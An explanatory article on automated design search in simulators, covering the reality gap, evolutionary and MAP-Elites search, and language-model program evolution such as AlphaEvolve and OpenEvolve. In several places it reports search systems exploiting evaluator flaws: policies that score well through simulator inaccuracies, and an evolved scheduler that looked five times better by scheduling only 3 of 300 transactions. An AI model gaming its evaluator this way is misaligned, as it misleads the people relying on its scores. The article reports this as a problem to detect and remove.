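# Searching for new designs in detailed simulators

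## What a search in a simulator consists of

A simulator is a program that predicts how something would behave, using physical laws, rules or patterns in data. Engineers use simulators to check a design before they pay to build it. If the simulator is fast enough, a second program can propose the designs too. It proposes a design, runs the simulator on it, reads the result and proposes another, thousands or millions of times. People have used this method to design robots, physics instruments, computer systems, chips, molecules and materials, and it has produced some designs that no engineer had drawn. The method is cheap because designs that fail in the simulator don't get built, but the simulator's predictions can be wrong.

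The idea dates back to at least 1963, when two IBM researchers published a program that searched for logic circuits to recognise printed characters and scored each circuit on sample characters. Operations researchers later developed simulation-based optimisation, a family of methods for maximising the output of a simulation when that output is noisy or slow to compute. In the early 1990s, groups in Lausanne and at the University of Sussex evolved control programs for robots whose bodies people had already designed. In evolutionary robotics, the field that grew from such work, a search starts with random designs, discards the worst and replaces them with altered or recombined copies of the better ones. Karl Sims evolved bodies along with their controllers in 1994, but his creatures existed only in simulation. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack 3D-printed the first evolved robots in 2000. In the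 2020s, some groups began using language models to propose candidates, each written as a program.

### The loop and its two scores

A candidate, written x, is one design, program or control policy (a rule by which a robot picks its next movement). The search space is the set of all candidates that the chosen way of describing designs can express.

The search program proposes a candidate design x. The simulator computes what x would do, for instance how far a beam bends under a load, and a scoring routine reduces that result to a single number. The search program compares the number with earlier ones, keeps or drops x, and proposes the next candidate based on what it has kept. These steps repeat until the computing budget runs out or the scores stop rising. The simulator and the scoring routine together form the evaluator, and their output is the simulated objective, J_sim(x).

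People care about the real objective, J_real(x), which is how well x does its job once built or deployed. Finding its value requires making x and measuring it, and the search avoids that expense. The search instead returns the candidate with the highest J_sim it has found, and its users hope that J_real is also high for that candidate.

The difference between the two scores is the reality gap of x. In robotics, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines each J as the total reward that a policy can expect to collect over a run, with later rewards counting for less, and takes the absolute difference |J_sim − J_real|. The paper calls this the "performance gap" and uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated and real surroundings that causes it. The absolute value doesn't show whether a candidate does better or worse in reality than in the simulator,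 which matters in practice because a shortfall may mean a broken machine. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that when policies learn only in simulation, the winning policy's simulated score systematically overestimates its real performance.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates both scores. A lamp must sit 100 cm out from a wall and 50 cm above the bracket that holds its arm. A candidate is a pair of numbers, the arm's length L and its angle θ above the horizontal. The simulator first places the tip where it would be if the arm didn't bend, L cos θ out from the wall and L sin θ above the bracket. It then lowers the tip by 4 cm × L³ × cos² θ, with L in metres, because bending under a weight at the tip grows with the cube of the length. J_sim is minus the distance in centimetres from the tip to the target, so an arm whose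 tip lands exactly on the target scores 0.

The search starts from an arbitrary guess, A, whose tip ends up 86.6 cm out and 47.0 cm up. In the second round it changes one number at a time and keeps the longer arm, B. In the third it varies B the same way and keeps D.

| Round | Candidate | Length | Angle | J_sim | J_real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 cm | 30° | −13.7 | −13.2 |
| 2 | B | 115 cm | 30° | −3.0 | −1.7 |
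| 2 | C | 100 cm | 35° | −18.7 | −16.2 |
| 3 | D | 115 cm | 28° | −1.7 | −5.6 |
| 3 | E | 120 cm | 30° | −6.2 | −6.0 |

The last column, which is not available to the search, gives the results assuming that the real bracket bends by two degrees under the lamp's weight. The simulator treats the bracket as rigid, so more rounds would not reveal the error. The winner, D, has a reality gap of 3.9 cm. B, which the search dropped in favour of D, would have come within 1.7 cm of the target and been the better arm. This is a rank reversal, in which simulator error changes which of two candidates looks better. If the error had shifted all five scores by the same amount, the search would still have chosen the best arm, even though every prediction was wrong.

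### Tuning a design and searching for one

The lamp search could only return a straight arm on a wall bracket, because a person had chosen that design and the program adjusted only the arm's length and angle. It could not add a cable above the arm or a strut below it, though either might fix the droop at little cost. A search can find such designs only if its way of describing designs can include cables and struts. Its candidates then differ in which parts they have and how the parts connect, as well as in the sizes of the parts.

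Physicists have used both kinds of search to design gravitational-wave detectors, which use laser light to pick up tiny distortions of space-time. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) describe the older practice as small-scale tuning, in which people draw the layout and a computer sometimes finds the best laser power or the best reflectivity for each mirror. Their own search also covers the layouts, whose number grows very quickly as parts are added. Their main text gives more than 100 million arrangements for ten mirrors and beam splitters, while the count in their appendix is already over a billion for eight. If each part has two adjustable numbers, tuning any one of the ten-part arrangements is a 20-dimensional problem.

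When a structural search produces a better score, the improvement may come from better parameter settings rather than from the new structure. To separate the two, Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 parameters of LIGO Voyager, a human design for a next-generation detector, for each target before comparing it with their results. They argue that a candidate that beats the tuned version must have a better layout, not just better settings. This is a fair control, and many comparisons lack one as good, but it depends on how thoroughly they tuned Voyager, because a gradient method climbs from its starting point and can stop at a local peak.

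The two kinds of search also overlap. If a template is large enough and has many parts that the program can shrink to nothing, the program can choose a structure by setting parameters.

### Three conditions for success

Krenn and colleagues conclude that search of this kind can succeed wherever there is an enormously large search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective function. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave nearly the same list in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024): a massive combinatorial space, a clear objective, and "either lots of data and/or an accurate and efficient simulator". His version does not strictly require a simulator, because a model that has learned from enough data can take its place. Both lists come from people whose searches had worked, and neither source tests its list by removing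 a condition.

A search can do little in a small space of designs. For the lamp arm, combining every whole centimetre from 50 to 200 with every whole degree from 0 to 60 gives 9,211 candidates, and a laptop can score them all in moments. The best one may be useful, but it will not be a new kind of arm. The space for detectors is far larger. On its project page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, Adhikari's group estimates that one version of its search space contains roughly 10^30 configurations. The group guesses that people have explored about ten fundamentally distinct layouts in 60 years. The second figure is rough, but an error of a factor of a thousand would not change the comparison.

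The simulator must be both fast and reliable, but these requirements conflict because a more reliable simulator usually needs more computing time. Krenn and colleagues used about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or some 170 years on a single processor core, and they attribute this to the simulator. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* that computing time becomes a major limitation as set-ups grow more complex. A search with a slow simulator tries few candidates, so in a very large space it may end close to where it began. If the simulator is unreliable, the search may find an exploit, which is a candidate that scores well just by taking advantage of the simulator's inaccuracies. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score extremely well in simulation this way.

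The search loop needs a numerical objective for deciding which designs to keep, so "a comfortable chair" is not a usable goal until someone defines a way to measure comfort. A more common problem is an objective that leaves something out. Krenn and colleagues used a score that rewards sensitivity across a band of frequencies and subtracts two penalties. One rises steeply when the laser power passing through a mirror or beam splitter exceeds about 5 kilowatts, and the other when the light reaching a detector exceeds about 10 milliwatts. Without these penalties, the search could increase sensitivity by using power that would distort the optics. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot assembly test that counts pushing a part to the right depth as success, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Fixing that test requires changing the definition of success, which better physics alone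 would not do.

### Detail is not fidelity

A simulator can be detailed without being reliable. Its fidelity is how closely its predictions match reality for the use at hand, while its detail is how much it contains. In *Theoretic Interplay Between Abstraction, Resolution, and Fidelity in Model Information*, Moon and Hong (2013) treat a model as a set of pieces of information about the world, and count one model as more detailed than another if it contains all of the other's information and more. They prove that the more detailed model has higher fidelity, assuming that each model's rules of behaviour are the most realistic ones possible for the information it contains.

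Nearly everything depends on that assumption, and in practice it often fails. Suppose an engineer adds a flexible bracket to the lamp simulator but guesses its stiffness badly, so that the simulated bracket bends by six degrees when the real one bends by two. The new simulator includes a real feature that the old one lacked, but its error in the angle has doubled from two degrees to four.

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found the same thing with real robots. They trained walking robots to reach a goal indoors, using simulators with two levels of detail. The simple simulator moves the robot once a second, directly to where its commanded speed would have taken it. The detailed one computes the torques in the leg joints and the contacts with the ground 240 times a second. They tested the resulting policies on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot along five routes in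 an office lobby. The policy from the simple simulator reached the goal every time, while policies from the detailed one succeeded on 20–60% of attempts.

Five routes in one lobby is a small sample, and the result mixes two causes. The simple simulator was so much faster that its policies learned from ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. But there is separate evidence that the detailed physics misled the robots. One policy trained with detailed physics in a simulator called Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of trials there and in 22.3% with detailed physics in iGibson, a second simulator built on the same physics engine. By the definition above, the simpler simulator had the higher fidelity for the task of finding a route, although Truong and colleagues describe their finding as a victory for lower fidelity.

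Fidelity also varies across the search space. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (Taylor, Louis and Mocko, 2025) makes it an axiom that nobody can state a model's fidelity without stating the input conditions. Its example is approximating sin x as x, which is off by half a percent at 10 degrees and by 21 percent at 60 degrees. *Constructing a Metric for Fidelity in Model Validation* (Weeks, Jones and Key, 2022) makes the same point by comparing an invented missile simulation with test flights at four combinations of distance and launch angle. On the paper's scale from 0 to 1, the simulation has a true fidelity of 1.00 at one combination and 0.06 at another.

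This matters more for search than for ordinary engineering because people can check a simulator only against things that exist, while a structural search looks for designs that do not exist yet. A simulator's accuracy on familiar designs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it will be accurate on the design a search selects.

### Evaluators with no reality gap

Some searches run the same loop with an evaluator that checks each candidate exactly instead of predicting how it will behave. One example is the search for ways to multiply two matrices, which are grids of numbers, in as few steps as possible. The textbook method for two-by-two matrices uses eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a recipe that uses seven. In a search for such recipes, a candidate is a list of sums to multiply together and a rule for combining the products. The checker expands the algebra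 and compares it, term by term, with the definition of matrix multiplication. If every term agrees, the recipe is correct for all matrices. The check doesn't model a physical system, so J_sim and J_real are equal for correctness, and the search has no evaluator error to find unless the checking code has a bug.

Hassabis's lecture lists faster matrix multiplication and the containment of plasma for nuclear fusion as two successes of AI in science, but they are quite different as evidence about search in simulators. A correct matrix multiplication algorithm shows that a search can find rare things in a huge space. It is almost no evidence about whether the design that scores best in a simulator would work once built, because the algorithm never had to move from a simulator to the physical world.

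An exact checker is exact only about the property it checks. A recipe with fewer multiplications can still run slower on a particular chip, because moving numbers in and out of memory may take longer than multiplying them. Anyone who scores recipes by predicted running time is using a simulator again and has to account for the reality gap.

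## How candidates are proposed and selected

What the simulator returns limits how well a search program can choose the next candidate to simulate. Some simulators compute how the score would change with each number in the design, so the search can adjust those numbers in the direction that improves the score. Others return only the score, so the search has to try changes and keep those that help. If the candidates are computer programs, a language model can read the better ones and propose specific edits.

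### Gradient descent

Gradient descent needs derivatives, which measure how much the score changes when each adjustable number in the design changes slightly. The search starts from a random design, moves every number a small step in the direction that improves the score, and repeats until no small step helps. The name comes from minimising an error, but the same procedure can also maximise a score.

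According to the equations in the lamp example, J_sim at candidate A (100 cm long, at 30°) rises by about 0.93 per extra centimetre and falls by about 0.51 per extra degree, so the arm should be longer and lower. The search had no derivatives and did not reach a longer, lower arm until its fourth candidate.

A program can estimate derivatives from any simulator by changing one number at a time, but a design with 20 adjustable numbers then needs 20 extra runs for every step. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation inside the simulator and computes all 20 derivatives with roughly as much computation as a few runs. This works only if the tool can compute a derivative for every operation and the score changes smoothly. Derivatives are zero, undefined or misleading at jumps, such as when a robot's foot makes or loses contact with the floor or when the number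 of gears in a gearbox changes.

Even on a smooth score, the search can stop at a local peak, so engineers usually restart it from many random designs. If a fraction p of starting points leads to the best peak, n random starts find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, 100 starts give a 63% chance and 300 give 95%. In a very large search space, p may be so small that no practical number of restarts is likely to find the best peak.

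### Evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm, the method behind the evolved robots, needs only a score for each candidate. In each generation, it replaces the weaker candidates in its population with altered copies of better ones (mutation) or combinations of two (crossover). A candidate can be anything that a program can copy and alter, such as a wiring diagram or a robot's body plan, so the method suits searches over structure.

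Evolutionary search needs many simulator runs because most random changes make a design worse, and the simulator has to test them all. A population of 100 evolving for 500 generations takes 50,000 runs. On one processor, that is 14 hours at one second per run, or almost six years at one hour per run. For slow simulators, engineers often prefer Bayesian optimisation, which uses a fast approximation of the simulator, called a surrogate, to choose the next candidate.

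Evolution typically stalls when the descendants of one early success fill the population. Crossover then combines near-identical parents, and small mutations can't reach a different kind of design. One common remedy is to evolve several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copy a few candidates from one to another.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, keeps different kinds of design from competing with each other. The user chooses a few traits, such as weight and height, and divides the range of each into bins. The bins form a grid, and each cell holds the best candidate found so far with that combination of traits. The algorithm works as follows:

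1. Simulate some random candidates and record each one's score and traits.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its traits. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever candidate scores higher.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its candidate and alter the copy.
4. Simulate the copy and place it by the rule in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

The simulator must therefore supply traits as well as a score. The program can compute some traits, such as weight, from the design alone, but others, such as how long a walking robot keeps each foot on the ground, come from the simulation.

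Suppose the lamp search can now add a strut below the arm, and the two traits are weight and whether the lamp has a strut. The scores below are invented, and scores closer to zero are better.

| | Under 1 kg | 1 to 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Bare arm | P (−1.7) | R (−1.2) |
| Arm with strut | U (−0.6) | Q (−9.0), then S (−5.1) |

The search starts with P and Q. R, a thicker copy of P, fills an empty cell. S, a copy of Q with the strut in a better place, replaces Q because it scores higher in the same cell. A longer copy of R scores −4.0, which is better than the score of S, but the search discards it because it does not beat R, which already holds that cell. U, a thinner copy of S, fills the last cell and has the best score.

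A search that kept the two best scores overall would have dropped Q as soon as R appeared and never reached U. The first strut design scored badly because its strut was in the wrong place, but MAP-Elites kept that design, so the strut could be moved in later copies.

The method depends on the user's choice of traits. If the lamp grid had sorted arms by weight alone, R would have replaced Q. Adding more traits soon makes the grid too large. With ten bins per trait, two traits make 100 cells and six make a million. Most of the simulator's time may then go to improving designs that nobody wants.

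### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits candidates that act repeatedly, such as the controller of a walking robot. The simulator must accept one action at a time and return the robot's new state and a reward. It must also reset quickly, because training takes many runs.

The candidate is a policy, usually a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action in each state. The training program runs the policy many times and adds up the reward that followed each action, counting later rewards for less. It compares that total with the usual total from the same state, and adjusts the network so that actions with better results than usual become more likely. In the basic version, the change to the network's weights is proportional to the sum over time steps t of

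(G_t − b_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where G_t is the reward that followed step t, b_t is the usual reward from that state, and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient ∇ runs through the network, not the simulator, so the simulator can contain collisions and other jumps.

Training stalls when rewards are rare. A robot that chooses 50 actions a second makes 500 choices in ten seconds. If it earns a reward only for reaching a door, an untrained policy may never reach the door, so the training program gets no information about which actions are better. Engineers often add smaller rewards for progress, although a policy can sometimes earn those without completing the task. A search that also varies the robot's body may need to train a new policy for each body, which multiplies the computation.

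### Language models that edit programs

When the candidate is a computer program, random mutation works poorly because most random changes to code stop it from running. A language model can make larger changes that leave the program able to run, such as replacing a slow loop with a faster library function. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, used this approach to find new mathematical constructions. In 2025, the company's AlphaEvolve extended the approach to larger programs, including a scheduling rule for Google's data centres.

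An AlphaEvolve user provides a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that returns a score. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) divides such systems into five components. A prompt generator combines the problem description with earlier programs and their scores. A solution generator sends that prompt to one or more language models, which write a new program or edit an old one. An evaluator runs the program on a fixed set of test cases and scores it. The fourth component stores every program with its score, and the fifth selects which stored programs go into the next prompt. AlphaEvolve's database combines MAP-Elites with islands, so it holds varied programs as well as the best ones.

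OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve's main ideas. Its controller runs several language models and evaluators at once, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the rest. It omits some of AlphaEvolve's features, such as evolving the prompts.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows how OpenEvolve's selection rule can be built up from a simple one that always edits the best program so far. OpenEvolve instead picks from a pool of top programs and occasionally from the full history, and it runs more rounds with fewer new programs in each. It also shows the model additional programs as inspiration, uses MAP-Elites to keep those varied, and runs several islands.

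The evaluator must run unfamiliar code safely and return a score. Error messages help the model repair programs that crash. Cheng and colleagues report that these searches can stall by settling early on one approach, repeatedly proposing nearly the same program, or making edits that undo each other. The program with the best score may also have earned it by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

### The Berkeley case studies

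In an October 2025 paper, Cheng and colleagues at UC Berkeley applied this method to 11 problems in computer systems, mainly with OpenEvolve. They call the approach AI-Driven Research for Systems. They usually score candidates in a simulator, because a real system's full code is often too long for a prompt and a simulator can run orders of magnitude faster.

One problem concerns spot instances, spare cloud computers that cost 60 to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. A policy must finish a job by its deadline as cheaply as possible. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, compares the job's progress with a steady schedule and takes any available machine when the job is behind. A job that is behind therefore wastes time restarting if spot instances keep disappearing.

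The search used a simulator from the paper that introduced Uniform Progress, and showed the language models results from 30% of the recorded traces. By iteration 90, its policies tracked how often spot instances had recently been available. By iteration 180, they had safety margins that grew when supply was unstable. The best policy, from iteration 389, also waits when spot instances look unreliable and there is time to spare. It saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average across the full set of traces and met every deadline.

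The table lists eight of the 11 problems. The times and costs cover only the automated search. Researchers also spent between a few hours and a few days on each problem, writing prompts and setting up evaluators.

| Problem | Baseline | Result | Time and model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region | Published policy | 7% higher savings on average | 5 h, up to $20 |
| Spot instances, several regions | Adapted version of that policy | 26% lower cost | 1 h, up to $5 |
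| Balancing load across GPUs | Unpublished code from an AI lab | Same balance, 2 or 5 times faster | 5 h, up to $10 |
| Placing models on GPUs | Published method | 18.5% cheaper | 40 min, up to $5 |
| Reordering tables for language-model queries | Published method | Similar reuse of stored results, 3 or 3.9 times faster | 1 h, up to $7 |
| Ordering database transactions in batches | Greedy method | 20 or 34% better | Under 2 h, up to $20 |
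| Moving data between clouds | Published method | No gain | 1 h, up to $5 |
| Compressing a model's weights | Work in progress | Similar size, 14.2% worse text prediction | 12 h, up to $20 |

Three rows have two figures because the paper's summary table and its case studies report different values. For load balancing, the measured times support the larger figure, since the lab's code took 19.6 milliseconds and the evolved program took 3.7. In a harder version of the database problem, the scheduler must work quickly and without full knowledge of the transactions. On this version, the search only rediscovered the published algorithm, which the language models had probably seen in training.

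The paper also gives several figures for the savings from using spot instances in multiple regions. The 26% in its abstract is a reduction in cost, averaged over 106 traces. The baseline is a version of Uniform Progress that tries the local region first and then the others in turn, although the summary table labels it a single-region baseline. The introduction instead gives "roughly 30% greater savings" than an expert's policy. Read literally, this is an increase in the amount saved relative to full price, rather than a reduction in cost. Both figures would hold if the baseline cost about 54% of full price. Reducing that cost by 26% would bring it to about 40% of full price, so the saving would rise from 46% to 60%, an increase of about 30%. An overview of the case studies mentions a 48% improvement without naming the quantity. The 26% is the safest figure to cite because the paper describes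 the test behind it.

Cheng and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the method can do, because different students ran the studies without systematic tuning. Their follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives mixed support for that view and shows that one successful run is weak evidence of what the next will achieve. They ran three systems on ten problems, three times each, with 100 iterations per run. The best load-balancing program was now 13 times faster than the lab's code. But on the single-region spot problem, where a lower score is better, OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3. The human policy scored 101.7, and OpenEvolve had beaten it in October with 400 iterations. GEPA, in which a language model reviews in words why a candidate fell short, averaged 99.1 and 95.7 with the same models. On the problem with several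 regions, the averages with GPT-5 were 12 to 14% better than the human baseline, about half the October figure.

### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

The Berkeley studies compare evolved programs with human designs, so they don't show that evolution caused the gains. A language model might have produced an equally good program by writing many independent ones from the same task description. Several papers tested this possibility in 2026.

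*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each. Independent sampling, which writes every program from scratch and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. The second method writes a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts are rough.

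Gideoni and colleagues found that changing the set of possible answers helped far more than changing the search method on a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve and every method they tested had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

Gupta and colleagues compared 30 selection rules using four language models on three mathematical problems, with more than 3.1 million model calls in total. Their baseline edits only the best program so far. No rule was reliably better than this baseline across the 12 combinations of model and problem, and the full OpenEvolve design generally ranked below simpler ones. Because the baseline also edits earlier programs, these results are evidence against elaborate selection, but not against evolution as a whole.

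*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), from IBM, is the most direct test. It argues that earlier comparisons gave evolution too much computing power by counting programs instead of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, sampling should therefore get about six times as many attempts.

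The IBM group analysed 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) and five tasks. Each run lasted 200 iterations with GPT-5 mini. They also sampled 8,000 programs independently for each task. They removed programs that had exploited the evaluator, including a database scheduler that seemed five times better than the baseline because it scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. At equal token cost, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was 23 to 28% higher. The task in that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

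They repeated parts of the test with two other models. The table gives the ratio of evolution's best score to independent sampling's best score when both use the same number of tokens, as a range over the three systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
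| Moving data between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Ordering transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Placing models on GPUs | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

On the same data-transfer task, evolution's advantage is almost nothing with one model and more than 50% with another. The results with Gemini therefore undermine the broad claim that evolution adds little. The IBM group accept that the size of the advantage depends on the model as well as the task.

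Comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs also made less difference than the paper suggests. With GPT-5 mini, it reduced evolution's average advantage from 9% to 7% and brought only one more combination within the 5% margin. Removing the fraudulent programs had a much larger effect, reducing the most striking result from 5.06 to about 1.02.

Small ratios can also be misleading. The goal of the circle-packing task is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest possible total radius. The best total is about 2.636, so a 4% advantage is about 0.1, while the best results that Gideoni and colleagues list for AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve differ by only about 0.0001. The comparison may also understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising when the pool of independent samples ran out.

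Other results favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tests programs that allocate a mobile network's capacity, using 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. Independent prompting gained little after the first few attempts, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving. The comparison counts proposals, not tokens, but if sampling has levelled off, six times as many samples may not help much. *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley*, from the group that built AdaEvolve and EvoX, claims that these systems give the strongest open-source results on more than 200 tasks under fixed budgets, but it compares them with other evolutionary systems, not with independent sampling.

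*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) introduces a method in which a language model generates 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far. The best result is kept, and the process repeats. With equal numbers of model calls, Hill Sampling beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing and on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and roughly tied on a third problem. Its circle packing was the best published at the time and took under five hours on eight GPUs. Training the language model during the search raised the average score of its programs but lowered the best score, which makes training a poor choice when the search needs only one excellent candidate.

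These results support editing good programs on some tasks, but give little support for complicated rules about which programs to edit. Independent sampling is a sensible first test because it takes little compute and, as *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) explains, attempts that don't depend on earlier results can all run at once. However, comparing methods at equal token counts is fair only if evaluation takes almost no time. If each candidate needs an hour in a detailed simulator, six times as many samples also need six times as many simulator hours, so comparing methods at equal numbers of simulations would be fairer.

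### Dividing a budget between runs and rounds

A search with a fixed budget can start many short runs or continue a few for longer. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) find that the best division varies widely. On the task of placing models on GPUs, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Rankings also changed on the task of moving data between clouds, where EvoX was the worst of the three systems when each had one run and the best when each had 40. Papers in this field often report only one to three runs, so their rankings may not hold at other budgets.

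The main setting in SimpleTES, which Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, is how to divide a budget of evaluations. As *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes it, the user chooses the number of parallel runs, rounds per run and candidates per round. Each run keeps its own history. To choose which earlier solutions to show the language model, SimpleTES credits each solution with the success of later ones that the model produced after seeing it, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely used. A mediocre solution can therefore stay in use if the later solutions based on it do well.

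Ye and colleagues tested SimpleTES on 21 problems in six fields, using open-weight language models. They report a program that runs LASSO, a common statistical method, more than twice as fast as before, and a way of routing quantum circuits that cuts the extra operations by 24.5%. They also say SimpleTES consistently beat more elaborate systems, though these are the developers' own comparisons.

When a simulator is slow, it helps to test only some of the candidates that a model proposes. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) adds a selection step to SimpleTES. It limits the information given to the language model while it writes proposals, then uses what was learned from earlier results to choose among them. In tests with four parallel runs of ten rounds each, and 40 proposals per round in each run, this version reached higher final scores than the original on all five tasks. It also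 needed fewer evaluations to pass the original's final score.

### Agents that direct the search

In all the program searches so far, people choose the selection rule or the limits within which it can change. The language model receives only the programs selected by the rule. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) leaves these decisions to a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code over many steps.

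The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it can run experiments and write its own tools. A separate server holds a database of every idea, candidate and score. The agent can run any query on this database. For example, querying for the best candidate under each idea reproduces the selection rule of MAP-Elites. When the agent submits a candidate, the server runs the evaluator outside the sandbox, where the agent can't alter it. The server then returns the score with a short message about the state of the search.

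As a session gets longer, each step takes more compute because the model has to process everything so far again, and the agent can get stuck on an early idea. AgentDiscover therefore ends a session when the agent judges that it is stuck or when continuing would take more compute than starting afresh. A new agent takes over with the same database and tools but none of the earlier reasoning. On average across the experiments, resetting after more than five candidates without progress raised the chance of a new best score.

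An optional second agent reads the records of past sessions and writes advice for the next one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested this by copying searches partway through and giving advice to only one search in each pair. Across 15 pairs, 73% of the advised searches beat the previous best within two candidates, compared with 33% of the unadvised ones.

One test compared AgentDiscover with four other systems, at equal spending on language models, on writing a program that uses as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles for $25 and 960 for $100, while the best rival, EvoX, had reached 1,098 by $118. On 11 other mathematical and systems tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every rival with at most 100 submitted candidates. This comparison is less fair because AgentDiscover's agent can run many experiments before it submits anything, and those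 experiments don't count toward the 100.

Each entry in the main comparisons comes from a single run, and the Berkeley and IBM results show that single runs are unreliable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which strategies their agents followed. The agents may have rediscovered rules such as MAP-Elites, or done well mainly because they could experiment before submitting.

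## How a search reaches designs nobody specified

A score measures only what a candidate achieves. In the lamp search, a straight arm, a folded one and a lattice of wires would all earn the same score if their tips landed in the same place. An engineer usually starts from an arm that worked before and changes it where necessary. A search that starts from random designs can end at an arrangement an engineer would have rejected at a glance or never thought to draw.

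Even when the search space includes the unfamiliar arrangement, the search needs a way to reach it. A layout consists of yes-or-no choices, such as whether there is a mirror at a certain spot, but gradient descent can only adjust values that vary continuously. The physicists who searched for new gravitational-wave detectors solved this by treating every layout as a setting of one large template.

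### A template that contains many detectors

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles and compares the light that returns. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Extra mirrors keep the light bouncing along the arms, which strengthens the signal. Most of the field's big improvements since the 1980s have come from finding new places to put mirrors.

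In a search published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, Krenn and colleagues used a template they call the Quasi-Universal Interferometer. Caltech Experimental Gravity describes it as a square grid of identical cells. Each cell has up to four mirrors and a beam splitter, which passes part of the light and reflects the rest. Some cells also have a Faraday isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. Lasers and squeezers feed the grid from its edges. The squeezers lower the quantum noise in one property of light by raising it in another. Detectors at one edge measure the light that comes out.

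The layout depends on how reflective each part is. If a beam splitter reflects a fraction r of the light wave's amplitude, it passes a fraction t = √(1 − r²). At r = 0, all the light goes straight through, as if the part weren't there, and at r = 1 all of it is reflected. Raising r gradually from 0 to 1 therefore inserts a mirror in small steps. Each step changes the score slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the layout and the ordinary settings together.

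Familiar detectors are particular settings of the grid. If one beam splitter passes half the light, the cells along two lines are transparent, and each line ends in a full mirror, the grid becomes the two-armed interferometer that Albert Michelson used in the 1880s. The baseline design, Voyager, is another setting. The grid has roughly 100 to 1,000 adjustable numbers, depending on its size.

### What the score rewards

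To score a setting, the search ran Finesse, a simulator that physicists had already developed for interferometers. Finesse calculates how light travels through all the parts at a given frequency, how much noise reaches the detector and how strongly the output reacts to a gravitational wave. Physicists combine these results into the strain noise, which sets how faint a wave the detector can pick up. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which presents a later system for designing such detectors, writes the strain noise at frequency f as

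H(f) = √(N_q² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ D_a)² + (10⁻⁸ f D_f)²) / D_q.

N_q is the quantum noise at the output. D_a and D_f are the output's responses to small variations in the laser's brightness and frequency, and D_q is its response to a gravitational wave. The two constants are fixed conventions of the simulator. A lower H is better, so a design can improve equally well by reducing the output noise or increasing the signal. Some of the stranger designs improve mainly by amplifying the signal.
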